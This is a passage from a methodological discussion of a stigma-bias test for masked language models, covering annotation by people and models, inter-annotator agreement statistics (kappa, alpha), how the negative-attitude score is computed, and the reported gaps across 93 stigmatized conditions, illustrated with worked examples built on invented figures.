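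Regard would also help with the difficult words in the stigma test. An annotator judging regard could mark "hard" as neutral in the sentence about a homeless tenant, since an obstacle needn't reflect badly on the tenant, and "brave" as negative in the sentence about a neighbour with schizophrenia. But these prompts describe an act and give almost no information about the person, so annotators would have to infer a lot from one word and might disagree more often than they do about approval.

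Researchers often measure regard with a classifier instead of asking people. Sheng and colleagues produced one, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of models that write computer code, uses the average of its scores to measure harmful text. But when a regard classifier sees the name of a group, its score may depend on the name as well as the description, which is the problem Hutchinson and colleagues tried to avoid.

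### Language models as annotators

A large language model can follow written definitions, so it could in principle apply Mei and colleagues' four labels or judge regard, but its labels may not closely match people's.

Elsafoury and Hartmann asked four models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a sentence was hateful. They had built the sentences from toxic and non-toxic templates, so they knew the intended answers. One model, Aya, failed to give a yes or no for 78% of the sentences about British and American groups. The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect classifier, and reduced each model's score in proportion to its unusable answers. In English, no model scored above 0.58. The researchers judged the performance too poor to analyse these results further.

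Those models are weak by 2026 standards. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested 23 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They had the models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages, each about a person with one given attribute, such as a low income. They then looked for other attributes that appeared at least twice as often as expected, such as a basic education.

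The researchers recruited 247 people in Britain to find out which of these associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 according to whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, and each association got about eight ratings. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. The 23 models then rated the same associations.

The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.64). When Le Jeune and colleagues reduced the ratings to "harmful" or "benign", models agreed with people 77% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 61% for GPT-5 Nano to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4.

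These percentages are less impressive than they look. Of the 784 associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found when they pooled all the languages, people rated only 118 as harmful. A model that labelled all of them benign would have matched people's ratings on 85%. If the 77% refers to the same associations, the average model did worse than that. The correlation is more informative, because a model that always gave the same answer would have no correlation with people's ratings.

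The models' labels also consistently indicated less harm than people's labels did in associations involving education, employment, income, age, religion and immigration, and more harm in those involving gender. Le Jeune and colleagues think that training has made models very sensitive to the forms of bias that get the most attention and less sensitive to others.

This would be a problem for a study of stigma, since the 93 conditions include old age, poverty, unemployment and having less than a high school education. If a model labelled words more leniently when the sentence mentioned one of these, its labels would understate the stigma for that condition. Using several models would not correct the error, because models tended to agree with each other slightly more than they did with people.

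Letting a model label its own output is also risky. All 23 models produced associations that they themselves rated as harmful. They underestimated harm most for the attributes for which they produced the most associations.

The comparison is limited evidence about single words, because participants judged statements such as "when income level is low, education level is basic more often", which is a different task from deciding whether "hard" expresses disapproval of renting out a room. The stories were in ten languages, but all the participants lived in Britain, and people elsewhere might consider different things harmful.

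There is little reason to take these risks with a list of 445 words, which people can label in a few days. Machine annotators are more useful for long or varied text that nobody could read in full. Even then, it would be sensible to hide the condition from the model, as with human annotators, and to check a sample of its labels by hand for each type of condition.

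## Measuring agreement between annotators

The negative-attitude score depends on people's judgements of words, and two people may judge the same word differently. Researchers therefore ask at least two annotators to label the same words independently and measure how well the labels match. Mei and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for their 445 words. They don't say on how many words the annotators agreed, but one can work it out roughly. (Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, so there were probably two.)

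### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of words to which both annotators give the same label. It can be high even if they label the words at random. Suppose the only labels are "negative" and "other", and each annotator independently picks 90% of the words at random to call negative. On average, both will choose "negative" for 81% of the words and "other" for 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

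In 1960, the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the shares of words to which the two annotators give label $k$. If they kept these shares but ignored the words, they would both choose label $k$ with probability $a_k b_k$. Adding up over the labels gives the agreement to expect by chance:

$$p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

The most by which two annotators can beat chance is $1 - p_e$. If their observed agreement is $p_o$, they have beaten it by $p_o - p_e$. Kappa is the second amount as a fraction of the first:

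$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

To apply this to the 445 words, we need the share of each label. The shares below are invented and are the same for both annotators.

| Label | Share | Probability that both choose it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Negative | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
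| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Irrelevant | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.2750 |

Rearranging the formula gives $p_o = 0.275 + 0.83 \times 0.725 = 0.877$. The annotators would have agreed on about 390 words and disagreed on about 55. Assuming different shares doesn't change the number of disagreements much. Four equal shares would give 57, and shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would give 44.

Kappa also has a margin of error. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives the standard error for $n$ labelled items as

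$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n(1 - p_e)^2}}$$

which is about 0.021 here. The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.79 to 0.87. That is fairly narrow, because 445 words is a decent sample.

### Is 0.83 good?

Researchers usually answer this with a verbal scale. The two in the table have slightly different boundaries, and the table uses the older ones.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
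|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Strong up to 0.90, then almost perfect |

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, created their labels for ranges of kappa to discuss a single medical example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh considers that kind of scale too lenient for health research and would put little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. Mei and colleagues cite McHugh and correctly describe their agreement as "strong" on that scale, but the same agreement, with about 55 disputed words, would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

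McHugh also squares kappa to estimate how much of the data is reliable, so a kappa of 0.83 would mean that 69% is reliable. The rule comes from correlation coefficients, and it is hard to see why it should hold for matching labels. In the invented example, the annotators agreed on 88% of the words.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of notes from the University of York, takes the more sensible view that what counts as good agreement depends on what the labels are for. Disputes over 55 words probably make little difference to an average over 93 conditions and six models. But the score for one condition in one prompt may depend on only a few words, so a dispute over one of them could change it considerably.

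### When one label dominates

Kappa can fall sharply when nearly all the words get the same label, even if raw agreement stays the same. In each row below, two annotators label 100 words and disagree on ten, and each annotator labels five of those ten "negative". The numbers are invented.

| Both say "negative" | Both say "other" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
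| 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters almost always agree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item on which eight raters agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.027. On five other items, the raters gave identical answers throughout, and kappa could not be calculated because chance agreement was 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

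One response is that the chance correction is unrealistic, because annotators don't guess when they label a word as clearly negative as "terrible". McHugh points out that the correction assumes annotators guess on every item, independently of each other, and that this assumption is unwarranted.

But the low kappas also reflect real disagreement. In the second row, at least one annotator chose "other" for 15 words, and the annotators agreed on only five of those. If the study depends on telling the rare label from the common one, the 90% agreement overstates how reliably the annotators did so.

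The mix of labels in the stigma test probably varies between situations. If the babysitting prompts produce mostly negative words, kappa for those prompts could be low even if the annotators labelled them as carefully as the prompts about neighbours. Mei and colleagues report a single kappa for the whole test. McHugh recommends reporting raw agreement as well. It would be best to print the full table of one annotator's labels against the other's, since readers can calculate both figures from it.

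### Ordered labels, more annotators and missing labels

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, but calling a word positive when someone else calls it negative seems worse than calling it neutral. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels $i$ and $j$ a penalty $w_{ij}$, which is zero when the labels match and usually grows with the distance between them. If $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of words with that pair of labels and $e_{ij}$ the share expected by chance,

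$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

The example for which Landis and Koch devised their scale shows how much the penalties for disagreement can affect kappa. Two neurologists sorted 149 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for only 64 patients, and kappa is 0.21. If neighbouring classes count as agreement, they agreed on 128 patients, and kappa rises to 0.60. Because the same diagnoses can give such different values, researchers should choose the penalties before they see the labels.

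For the stigma test, it would be better to merge "positive" and "neutral" and calculate an ordinary kappa for three labels: negative, not negative and irrelevant. The score is the negative share of the total, so changing a word from positive to neutral doesn't affect it, and changing a word from negative to neutral affects it as much as changing it from negative to positive. Ordering the labels as negative, neutral, positive therefore doesn't suit the score. It also leaves out "irrelevant", so one would have to measure agreement on relevance separately.

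Cohen's kappa also can't handle three annotators, or an annotator who skips some words. Krippendorff's alpha can. (It is unrelated to the Cronbach's alpha that psychologists use on questionnaires.) It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here is a tiny invented example with three annotators and one missing label.

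| Word | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | Negative | Negative | Negative | 0 |
| fine | Positive | Positive | (missing) | 0 |
| safe | Positive | Positive | Positive | 0 |
| unusual | Negative | Neutral | Negative | 2/3 |

$D_o$ is the average of the last column, with each word weighted by how many labels it has. There are 11 labels in all, so $D_o$ is $(3 \times 2/3)/11 = 0.18$. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 11 differ. Five are negative, five positive and one neutral, so 70 of the 110 possible ordered pairs differ, and $D_e$ is 0.64. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.18/0.64$, or about 0.71. The calculation excludes any word with only one label, because there is no second label to compare it with. Alpha can also use penalties for ordered labels, as weighted kappa does.

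A third measure, Fleiss' kappa, extends the correction for chance agreement to several annotators, but its standard form requires the same number of labels for every word.

### High agreement and shared mistakes

Annotators can agree and both be wrong. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), the two authors labelled online comments themselves, with 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.87. This is good evidence that two people who work together can apply a definition in the same way, but much weaker evidence that anyone else would. The same limitation applies to Mei and colleagues' labels, which also came from researchers.

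Language models used as raters can make the same errors. The models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested agreed with each other more than people did, even though they understated the harm of associations about income and education. A high alpha among the models would therefore not have shown that their ratings were accurate.

Kappa also gives every word the same weight, whereas the score weights words by probability. Suppose that in one prompt "hard" has a probability of 0.20 and the other 49 words have a combined probability of 0.40. If the annotators disagree only about "hard", they agree on 98% of the words but only two-thirds of the probability. The 55 or so disputed words could all be near the bottom of the lists, or they could include the most common judgements in the study. One could find out by dividing the total probability of the undisputed words in each prompt by the total for all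 50 words.

Merging labels can also make agreement look better. The annotators for *AUTALIC* (2024), a collection of sentences labelled for prejudice against autistic people, could choose "Ableist", "Not Ableist" or "Needs More Context". The researchers merged the last two before calculating agreement, partly because annotators had said that unrelated sentences could count as not ableist. That was reasonable for *AUTALIC*, but in the stigma test, merging "neutral" and "irrelevant" would hide disagreements that affect the score, because only irrelevant words are left out of the total.

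### Whether annotators' identity and attitudes matter

The evidence comes mostly from work on offensive language, where annotators' attitudes seem to matter more consistently than their demographics. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black language less toxic, and African American English more toxic, than other annotators did. An earlier study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when they were told the likely dialect. Labels therefore depend on what annotators know as well as on who they are, which is another reason to hide the condition from people labelling words for the stigma test.

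Findings on the effect of annotators' demographics conflict, and part of the reason may be statistical. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with more than 205,000 labels. Their model accounts for differences in how strict annotators are and how offensive the texts are. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, but it did not account for differences in strictness between individual annotators.

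Some effects did appear in combination with the text. In one dataset, hateful words affected ratings more strongly the older the annotators were. Maurer and colleagues also report that annotators' attitudes played a strong role, though the patterns varied considerably between datasets. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out modest demographic differences.

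Whether annotators belong to the targeted group is a separate question from their age or gender in general. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, with three ratings from members of the targeted group and three from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

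Outsiders overlooked harm more often in posts about Asian people, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. These differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the 27.5% figure overstates how much of the disagreement is due to group membership. Krippendorff's alpha was only between 0.30 and 0.47, so two sets of three raters from the same group would also have disagreed on many posts.

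None of the eight groups is defined by illness or disability. Two studies from 2026 are more relevant to groups that are, and neither suggests that people with a condition share one view of it.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to judge sentences in short stories about someone with their own type of disability. All had some training or experience in diversity or disability issues. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.175 for reduced mobility to 0.396 for intellectual and learning disabilities. In a follow-up, a third of participants objected to a line in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" at the smell of fresh coffee. The researchers had deliberately chosen stories with subtle prejudice, so low agreement was likely. Even so, one blind annotator can't represent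 blind people in general.

In *StutterStigma-TR* (Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), four people with clinical and academic experience of stuttering, one of whom stutters, labelled Turkish posts as stigmatizing, supportive or neither. All four labelled a shared sample of 645 posts. They were unanimous on 427 and split three to one on 178. On the other 40, no three of them agreed. Any two of them agreed on 81% or 82% of the posts on average. An outsider who stutters then labelled 750 posts and matched the team's final label on 83.7%. This suggests that the outsider saw the posts much as the team did, but there was only one outsider, and labels settled by discussion are probably easier to match than one annotator's.

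Dölek and Sadeghzadeh report a kappa of 0.62 for this comparison, which seems too low for 83.7% agreement. If the 750 posts had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, chance agreement would be at most 0.41 and kappa at least 0.72. Either the sample had a different mix or one of the figures is wrong, and a table of the labels would show which.

No study here compares how people with and without a stigmatized condition label single words such as "hard". Both groups would presumably agree about "terrible", but people with schizophrenia might well object to "brave" in a sentence about having them as neighbours. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own labels and warns that researchers, clinicians, the public and people with mental illness may perceive stigma differently. Differences in labelling would partly cancel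 out in the stigma test, because an annotator who labels fewer words negative lowers the scores of both stigmatized and control conditions.

### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers usually reduce several labels to one, and what counts as prejudice can depend on the rule they use. *AUTALIC* takes the most common of three labels. Smith and colleagues kept any phrase that at least two of the 15 to 18 participants in a group found ableist for a similar reason. A majority rule would have discarded many of those phrases. Smith and colleagues' rule preserves minority objections, but it also makes a phrase more likely to count as ableist when more people read it.

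A single label can also hide disagreement between annotators. Le Jeune and colleagues published a list of harmful associations, all with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. It includes the association between low income and precarious employment, whose average rating appears to be only 3.0. If both figures are right, at least half of the raters gave it a 4 or 5, and the rest gave it about 2 or less on average. People were divided over whether it is a harmful stereotype or a fact about poverty.

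The simplest way to keep this information in the stigma test is to calculate the gap separately with each annotator's labels. If the gap is 0.20 with one person's labels and 0.22 with another's, the disputed words hardly matter, but if the two gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, the result is unreliable even when kappa is high.

### What to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complained that many studies use the wrong statistic or leave out what readers need to interpret it. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, made much the same complaint 11 years later. A good report on labels for the stigma test would include:

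- how many annotators there were, how the researchers recruited them, and whether any have the conditions in question
- the instructions, and whether annotators could see the condition
- the full table of labels from before any discussion, with raw agreement, kappa or alpha, and a confidence interval
- any merging of labels, and the rule for settling disputes
- agreement weighted by the probability of the words
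- the gap calculated with each annotator's labels

Some studies already do parts of this. *ToxiREX* (2026) lists each annotator's position and experience of toxic language, which shows that one of its three Turkish annotators had often been targeted and the other two never had. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh describe in detail their annotators and how they disagreed, but outside the shared sample, one person first labelled each post and the team discussed only the difficult cases.

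A panel of people with depression or a criminal record could improve the stigma test by labelling its vocabulary. The list has only 445 words, so labelling it would take each person about an hour and a quarter at ten seconds a word.

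## Computing the score, and the results for 93 conditions

Once every predicted word has a label, Mei and colleagues calculate a negative-attitude score for each prompt and average the scores for each condition. They then subtract the average for the controls from the average for the stigmatized conditions.

### The score for one prompt

Let $P_{\text{pos}}$, $P_{\text{neu}}$ and $P_{\text{neg}}$ be the total probabilities of the positive, neutral and negative words among the model's top 50. The score is the negative share:

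$$s = \frac{P_{\text{neg}}}{P_{\text{pos}} + P_{\text{neu}} + P_{\text{neg}}}$$

The score is 0 if none of the relevant words is negative and 1 if all of them are. Suppose a model gives the following made-up probabilities in a prompt about renting a room to someone with depression.

| Label | Total probability |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.24 |
| Neutral | 0.08 |
| Negative | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 |
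| Outside the top 50, so unlabelled | 0.15 |

The relevant words add up to 0.80, and 0.48 divided by 0.80 is 0.60. The model would fill the blank with a negative word between 48% and 63% of the time, depending on the unlabelled words, so 0.60 is not the probability of a negative word.

Different labels or a different cutoff would change the score:

| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 / 0.80 | 0.60 |
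| A negative word with a probability of 0.12 becomes neutral | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.45 |
| The same word becomes irrelevant | 0.36 / 0.68 | 0.53 |
| All the unlabelled words count as negative | 0.63 / 0.95 | 0.66 |
| All the unlabelled words count as positive or neutral | 0.48 / 0.95 | 0.51 |

In this example, one disputed word affects the score more than all the words beyond the cutoff. That word could easily be "hard", which may express disapproval or just describe a practical obstacle. The last two rows are extremes, since the unlabelled words are probably a mixture and some would be irrelevant.

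The top 50 words in this example have 85% of the probability, but on some of the real prompts they may have little more than 50%. If they had exactly half, with 0.05 on irrelevant words and 0.27 of the other 0.45 on negative ones, the score would still be 0.60. But it would be 0.81 if the words outside the top 50 were all negative and 0.28 if they were all non-negative, so the score is nearly useless on its own.

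The gap is less sensitive to labelling than a single score, because relabelling a word changes the scores of the controls too. Suppose that, for the same prompt about a healthy tenant, negative words have a total probability of 0.28 and all relevant words have 0.80. This gives a score of 0.35 and a gap of 0.25 from the score for depression. "Hard" has a probability of 0.12 for depression and 0.07 for the healthy tenant. Relabelling it as neutral lowers the two scores to 0.45 and 0.26, and reduces the gap by about a quarter, to 0.19.

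Leaving out the unlabelled words probably makes the measured gap a little too large. If they were equally negative in both prompts, including them would shrink the gap to 84% of its measured size (0.80 divided by 0.95).

### From prompts to conditions

People's answers to the seven questions of the Social Distance Scale add up to one total, and Mei and colleagues similarly average the scores for the seven prompts in each template. They also average across sub-conditions, such as "Latina" and "Latino", where a condition has them. This leaves each condition with 24 scores, one for each of the four templates in each of the six models, and their average is the condition's overall score.

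All the averages use equal weights, so the overall score is the plain average of 168 prompt scores (or 144, if the experiment left out the marriage question, as the paper's appendix suggests). Relabelling a word that appears in only one prompt would hardly matter, since even changing that prompt's score from 0.60 to 0.45 would move the average of 168 scores by less than 0.001. But the same few words top many of the lists, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes in their labels. Relabelling "hard", for example, would push most of the 168 scores in the same direction.

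Equal weights also give a lot of influence to prompts for which the model predicts mostly irrelevant words. Suppose relevant words have a total probability of 0.80 on one prompt, including 0.48 for negative words, so the score is 0.60. On another prompt, relevant words have only 0.05, including 0.04 for negative words, so the score is 0.80. The average is 0.70, even though the second prompt has a sixteenth as much relevant probability. Adding up the probabilities before dividing would give 0.52 / 0.85, or 0.61. The paper doesn't report the probability of irrelevant words, so it is unclear how often this happens. Recalculating the scores with both methods would show how much the choice affects them.

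### The gap in six models

All six models that Mei and colleagues tested had higher average scores for the stigmatized conditions than for the controls. The average gap was 0.21, and the table lists the gap for each model.

| Model family | Gap in the smaller model | Gap in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | 0.10 | – |
| XLNet | – | 0.23 |

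Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that negative words were "on average, 20 percent higher" in probability for the stigmatized conditions, by which they mean 20 percentage points. If the controls averaged 0.40, a 20 percent increase would bring the score to 0.48, while an increase of 20 percentage points would bring it to 0.60.

The relative difference is at least twice the reported "20 percent". Every control but one scored below 0.5, so the controls averaged at most about 0.52, and the difference of 0.21 is at least about 40% of their average.

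Larger models may have larger gaps. RoBERTa-large has a larger gap than RoBERTa-base, which was trained on the same text, and DistilBERT, the smallest model, has the smallest gap. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found something similar with a different test, which measured whether generative models associate Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. Larger and newer models, such as Claude-4.5-sonnet and GPT-5.1, had the strongest associations.

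The evidence from the masked models is weak, though. The two BERTweet models differ by only 0.01, and DistilBERT was also trained on less varied text than the RoBERTa models, with no news or Reddit content.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is fair either. If a model's predictions didn't depend on the end of the sentence, it would predict the same words for every tenant, and its gap would be zero. DistilBERT's predictions may change less than other models' with any change in the prompt. Dividing each model's gap by the standard deviation of its scores across conditions would help check this. If the standard deviation were 0.05 for DistilBERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa-large, the gap would be two standard deviations in both, and DistilBERT would separate the two groups just as clearly.

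### Could the gap be chance?

Mei and colleagues give no significance test or confidence interval for the gap. The only p-value in their paper is for the correlation with sentiment classifiers.

Similar studies do test their differences for statistical significance, and sometimes don't find it. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023), which also tested BERT and RoBERTa, reports higher bias scores against marginalized groups than against other groups for gender, race, social class and disability, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

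Lin and colleagues report a p-value and an effect size for each dimension of stigma in each model. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. They compared how strongly RoBERTa prefers female over male words for mental illness and for physical illness. The preference differed clearly in the avoidance prompts (d = 0.86, p = 0.0009) but was almost the same in the prompts about danger (d = 0.09, p = 0.73).

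For the 93 stigmas, the published counts make a rough test possible. The overall score was above 0.5 for 78 of the 93 stigmatized conditions but for only one of the 29 controls, "skinny". Those 78 conditions therefore scored higher than 28 of the controls. If one picks a stigmatized condition and a control at random, the stigmatized one has the higher score at least 81% of the time, since

$$\frac{78 \times 28}{93 \times 29} = 0.81$$

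If the labels "stigmatized" and "control" were shuffled at random among the 122 conditions, the chance that at most one of the 29 controls would be above 0.5 is less than one in a trillion. The true odds are less extreme because many conditions are near-duplicates, such as breast cancer and breast cancer in remission, but chance is still not a plausible explanation for the gap. The weak list of controls is a plausible explanation for at least part of it, and no significance test can rule that out.

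An interval would still be useful, because it would show how precisely the study measured the gap. With standard deviations of $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_C$ in the two groups, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{93} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{29}}$$

If both standard deviations were 0.12 (an invented figure), the standard error would be about 0.026, and the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 0.16 to 0.26. Three-quarters of the uncertainty would come from the controls, because there are so few. Adding more controls would narrow the interval much more than adding more stigmas.

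The calculation uses conditions as its units. If similarly worded prompts get similar answers, treating each prompt as a separate observation makes the interval too narrow. This could affect the Straattaal study, which pooled the scores from all versions of its prompts for each model and tested them together against zero. Counting the thousands of prompts separately would cause the same problem in the stigma test. It would be better to draw whole conditions at random many times, keeping near-duplicates together, and measure how much the gap varies.

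### What the averages hide

An overall score of 0.60 could come from scores of 0.60 in every model and template, or from 0.90 in half of them and 0.30 in the other half. In the second case, the wording or the model matters more than the condition. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mostly on pooled results, which can hide how models treat particular groups. They don't report scores for individual groups in individual models, but suggest doing so in future work.

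Pooling also hides which situations the bias appears in. A condition that scores 0.45 on six of the seven questions and 1.00 on the question about looking after children averages 0.53. It counts among the conditions above 0.5, although the model leans towards negative words in only one situation. A condition that scores 0.53 on all seven questions has the same average. The difference matters to a company that screens tenants, because the model leans towards negative words outside childcare only for the second condition.

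The first template may also need separate treatment, because it suggests the answers "unlikely" and "likely". If the annotators labelled "unlikely" negative and a model often repeated it, a quarter of that model's result would depend largely on one word.

At a score of 0.5, negative words have as much probability as positive and neutral words together. This threshold has no special significance, and the scores would fall differently around it if the annotators had been stricter about what is relevant. A condition at 0.51 isn't meaningfully different from one at 0.49. The threshold is useful for comparing the two groups, but not for deciding which conditions models are biased against.

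Mei and colleagues published their predictions, so anyone can separate these results by model, template and situation. A table of the gap for each combination would have at most 168 cells and take little extra work.

### The highest and lowest scores

The three highest scores were for being a sex offender, having sex for money and having a criminal record. Scores were also high for conditions related to physical traits, disease, disability and drug use. The lowest scores among the stigmatized conditions were for ethnic groups.

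The ranking does not follow how severe an illness is or how unpleasant a condition is to have. Lung cancer is worse to have than a criminal record, and text about the disease is full of grim words, yet a criminal record scored near the top. This suggests that the scores at least partly reflect disapproval and not just suffering. The evidence is weak, however, because text about crime is also full of negative words.

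### When refusal is reasonable

The highest score is for being a sex offender, which most people would consider a good reason to refuse someone as a babysitter. A negative answer to the babysitting prompt counts as bias if "bias" means any systematic difference between groups, but not if it means an unfair one.

Mei and colleagues start from the first meaning. They write that a model without bias should show no difference between stigmatized and non-stigmatized conditions. They then give reasons to think the difference is also unfair. They warn about illegal discrimination in housing, and add that people almost never choose most of these conditions and that the law protects some of them.

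The housing argument works well for disability and disease, where the law and most people's sense of fairness agree, but it doesn't cover the whole list of conditions. Gueorguieva and Caliskan point out that being poor, for example, is not a protected class under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. A landlord who turns away a gang member may well be acting legally too.

Choice is a less convincing criterion. People choose to smoke or get tattoos, but that doesn't make it fair to refuse them a job. People can change their religion, and the law protects it anyway. When someone refuses a sex offender as a babysitter, the risk to the child matters, not whether the offender chose his condition.

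A better criterion would be whether the condition is relevant to the situation. A sex offence is relevant to babysitting but hardly to working in the same office. Researchers could mark which of the 651 combinations (93 conditions in seven situations) justify a refusal, and calculate the gap without them. They should base this on evidence of risk rather than on a poll. Many people might think it reasonable to refuse a babysitter with HIV, although HIV doesn't spread through ordinary contact, and using a poll would then leave out some of the prejudice the test is meant to measure.

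Such a correction would probably not change the main result much. Suppose the stigmatized conditions average 0.60, and the five most contestable ones (sex offender, drug dealing, gang membership, a criminal record and parole) all have the maximum score of 1. Leaving them out lowers the average to 0.58, which narrows the gap by about 0.02.

Leaving out the babysitting question can't remove the whole average gap either. Even if every stigmatized condition scored 1 on that question and every control scored 0, it would contribute only one seventh, or 0.14, to a gap of 0.21. The rest would have to come from the other situations, such as renting, working and living nearby. Justified caution therefore explains some individual scores, including the highest, much better than it explains the gap.

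### Low scores for ethnic groups

The relevant comparison for ethnic groups is with the two ethnic controls, "Caucasian" and "European American". Ethnic groups score low compared with other stigmas, such as drug use, but that doesn't show that the models have little ethnic prejudice. If "Black" scored 0.45 and "European American" 0.30 (both figures are invented), the difference would be large, even though neither score looks alarming. Mei and colleagues don't report this difference for ethnicity or any other category.

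The questions may also suit some kinds of prejudice better than others. Pachankis and Wang describe three social functions that stigmas can serve: helping people avoid disease, enforcing social norms, and letting a powerful group exploit a weaker one. Race and ethnicity are the clearest example of the third. A questionnaire about social distance suits the avoidance of disease well, because people who fear infection want to keep away. But exploitation doesn't require distance, since an employer may willingly hire people from an ethnic group he despises and underpay them.

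Prejudice can also take forms that would leave a neutral or positive word in the blank. Pachankis and Wang mention sitting farther away from someone, avoiding eye contact, and giving compliments based on racial stereotypes, such as praising Black people as good athletes. None of these would produce a negative word in "It is ____ for me to have someone who is Black as a neighbour".

Another possibility is that the models learned from text in which people rarely reject ethnic groups so openly. Many writers would say outright that they don't want a drug user next door. Someone who feels the same way about Asian Americans may keep quiet, use a code word, or use a slur instead of the polite name in the prompt. The test would then underestimate the prejudice in the text, and perhaps in the model.

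Models that write text show a similar pattern. Gueorguieva and Caliskan found the fewest biased answers, 11%, for the cluster of sociodemographic stigmas such as being Asian American or old. They suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias against protected groups may be responsible. That can't explain the low scores in the masked models, which had learned only to predict words, with no later training in how to treat people. Either the explicit rejection of ethnic groups is rarer in the training text, or the prompts are bad at detecting it. Comparing the polite names with other names for the same groups would help show which explanation is right.

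### Comparing the scores with people's answers

The most direct test of the prompts would be to correlate the models' scores with the social distance that experts and members of the public wanted from the same 93 stigmas in the study by Pachankis and colleagues. If $m_i$ is the model score for stigma $i$ and $h_i$ the human rating, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})(h_i - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}}$$

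where $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the averages. It is 1 if the model scores rise in exact proportion to the human ratings and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. The calculation uses only the stigmatized conditions, so the doubtful choice of controls doesn't affect it. Mei and colleagues don't report it.

Some of the 93 stigmas, such as breast cancer, would be especially informative. People probably feel sympathy for someone with breast cancer and hardly mind having her as a neighbour, but words near "breast cancer" tend to be grim. If the models gave breast cancer a high score and people wanted little distance from those who have it, the score would be measuring unpleasantness rather than rejection.

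Unpleasantness could also produce a high correlation by itself, because people may reject many of the conditions that have unpleasant names. A partial correlation removes this effect. Let $u$ be a rating of how unpleasant each condition sounds in general. Then

$$r_{mh \cdot u} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mu}\, r_{hu}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mu}^2)(1 - r_{hu}^2)}}$$

Suppose the model scores correlate at 0.60 with the human ratings of distance and at 0.75 with unpleasantness, and that distance and unpleasantness correlate at 0.65. The partial correlation between the model scores and distance, controlling for unpleasantness, is then only 0.22, so the original 0.60 would mostly reflect unpleasantness. A partial correlation that stayed near 0.60 would be strong evidence that the prompts measure rejection.

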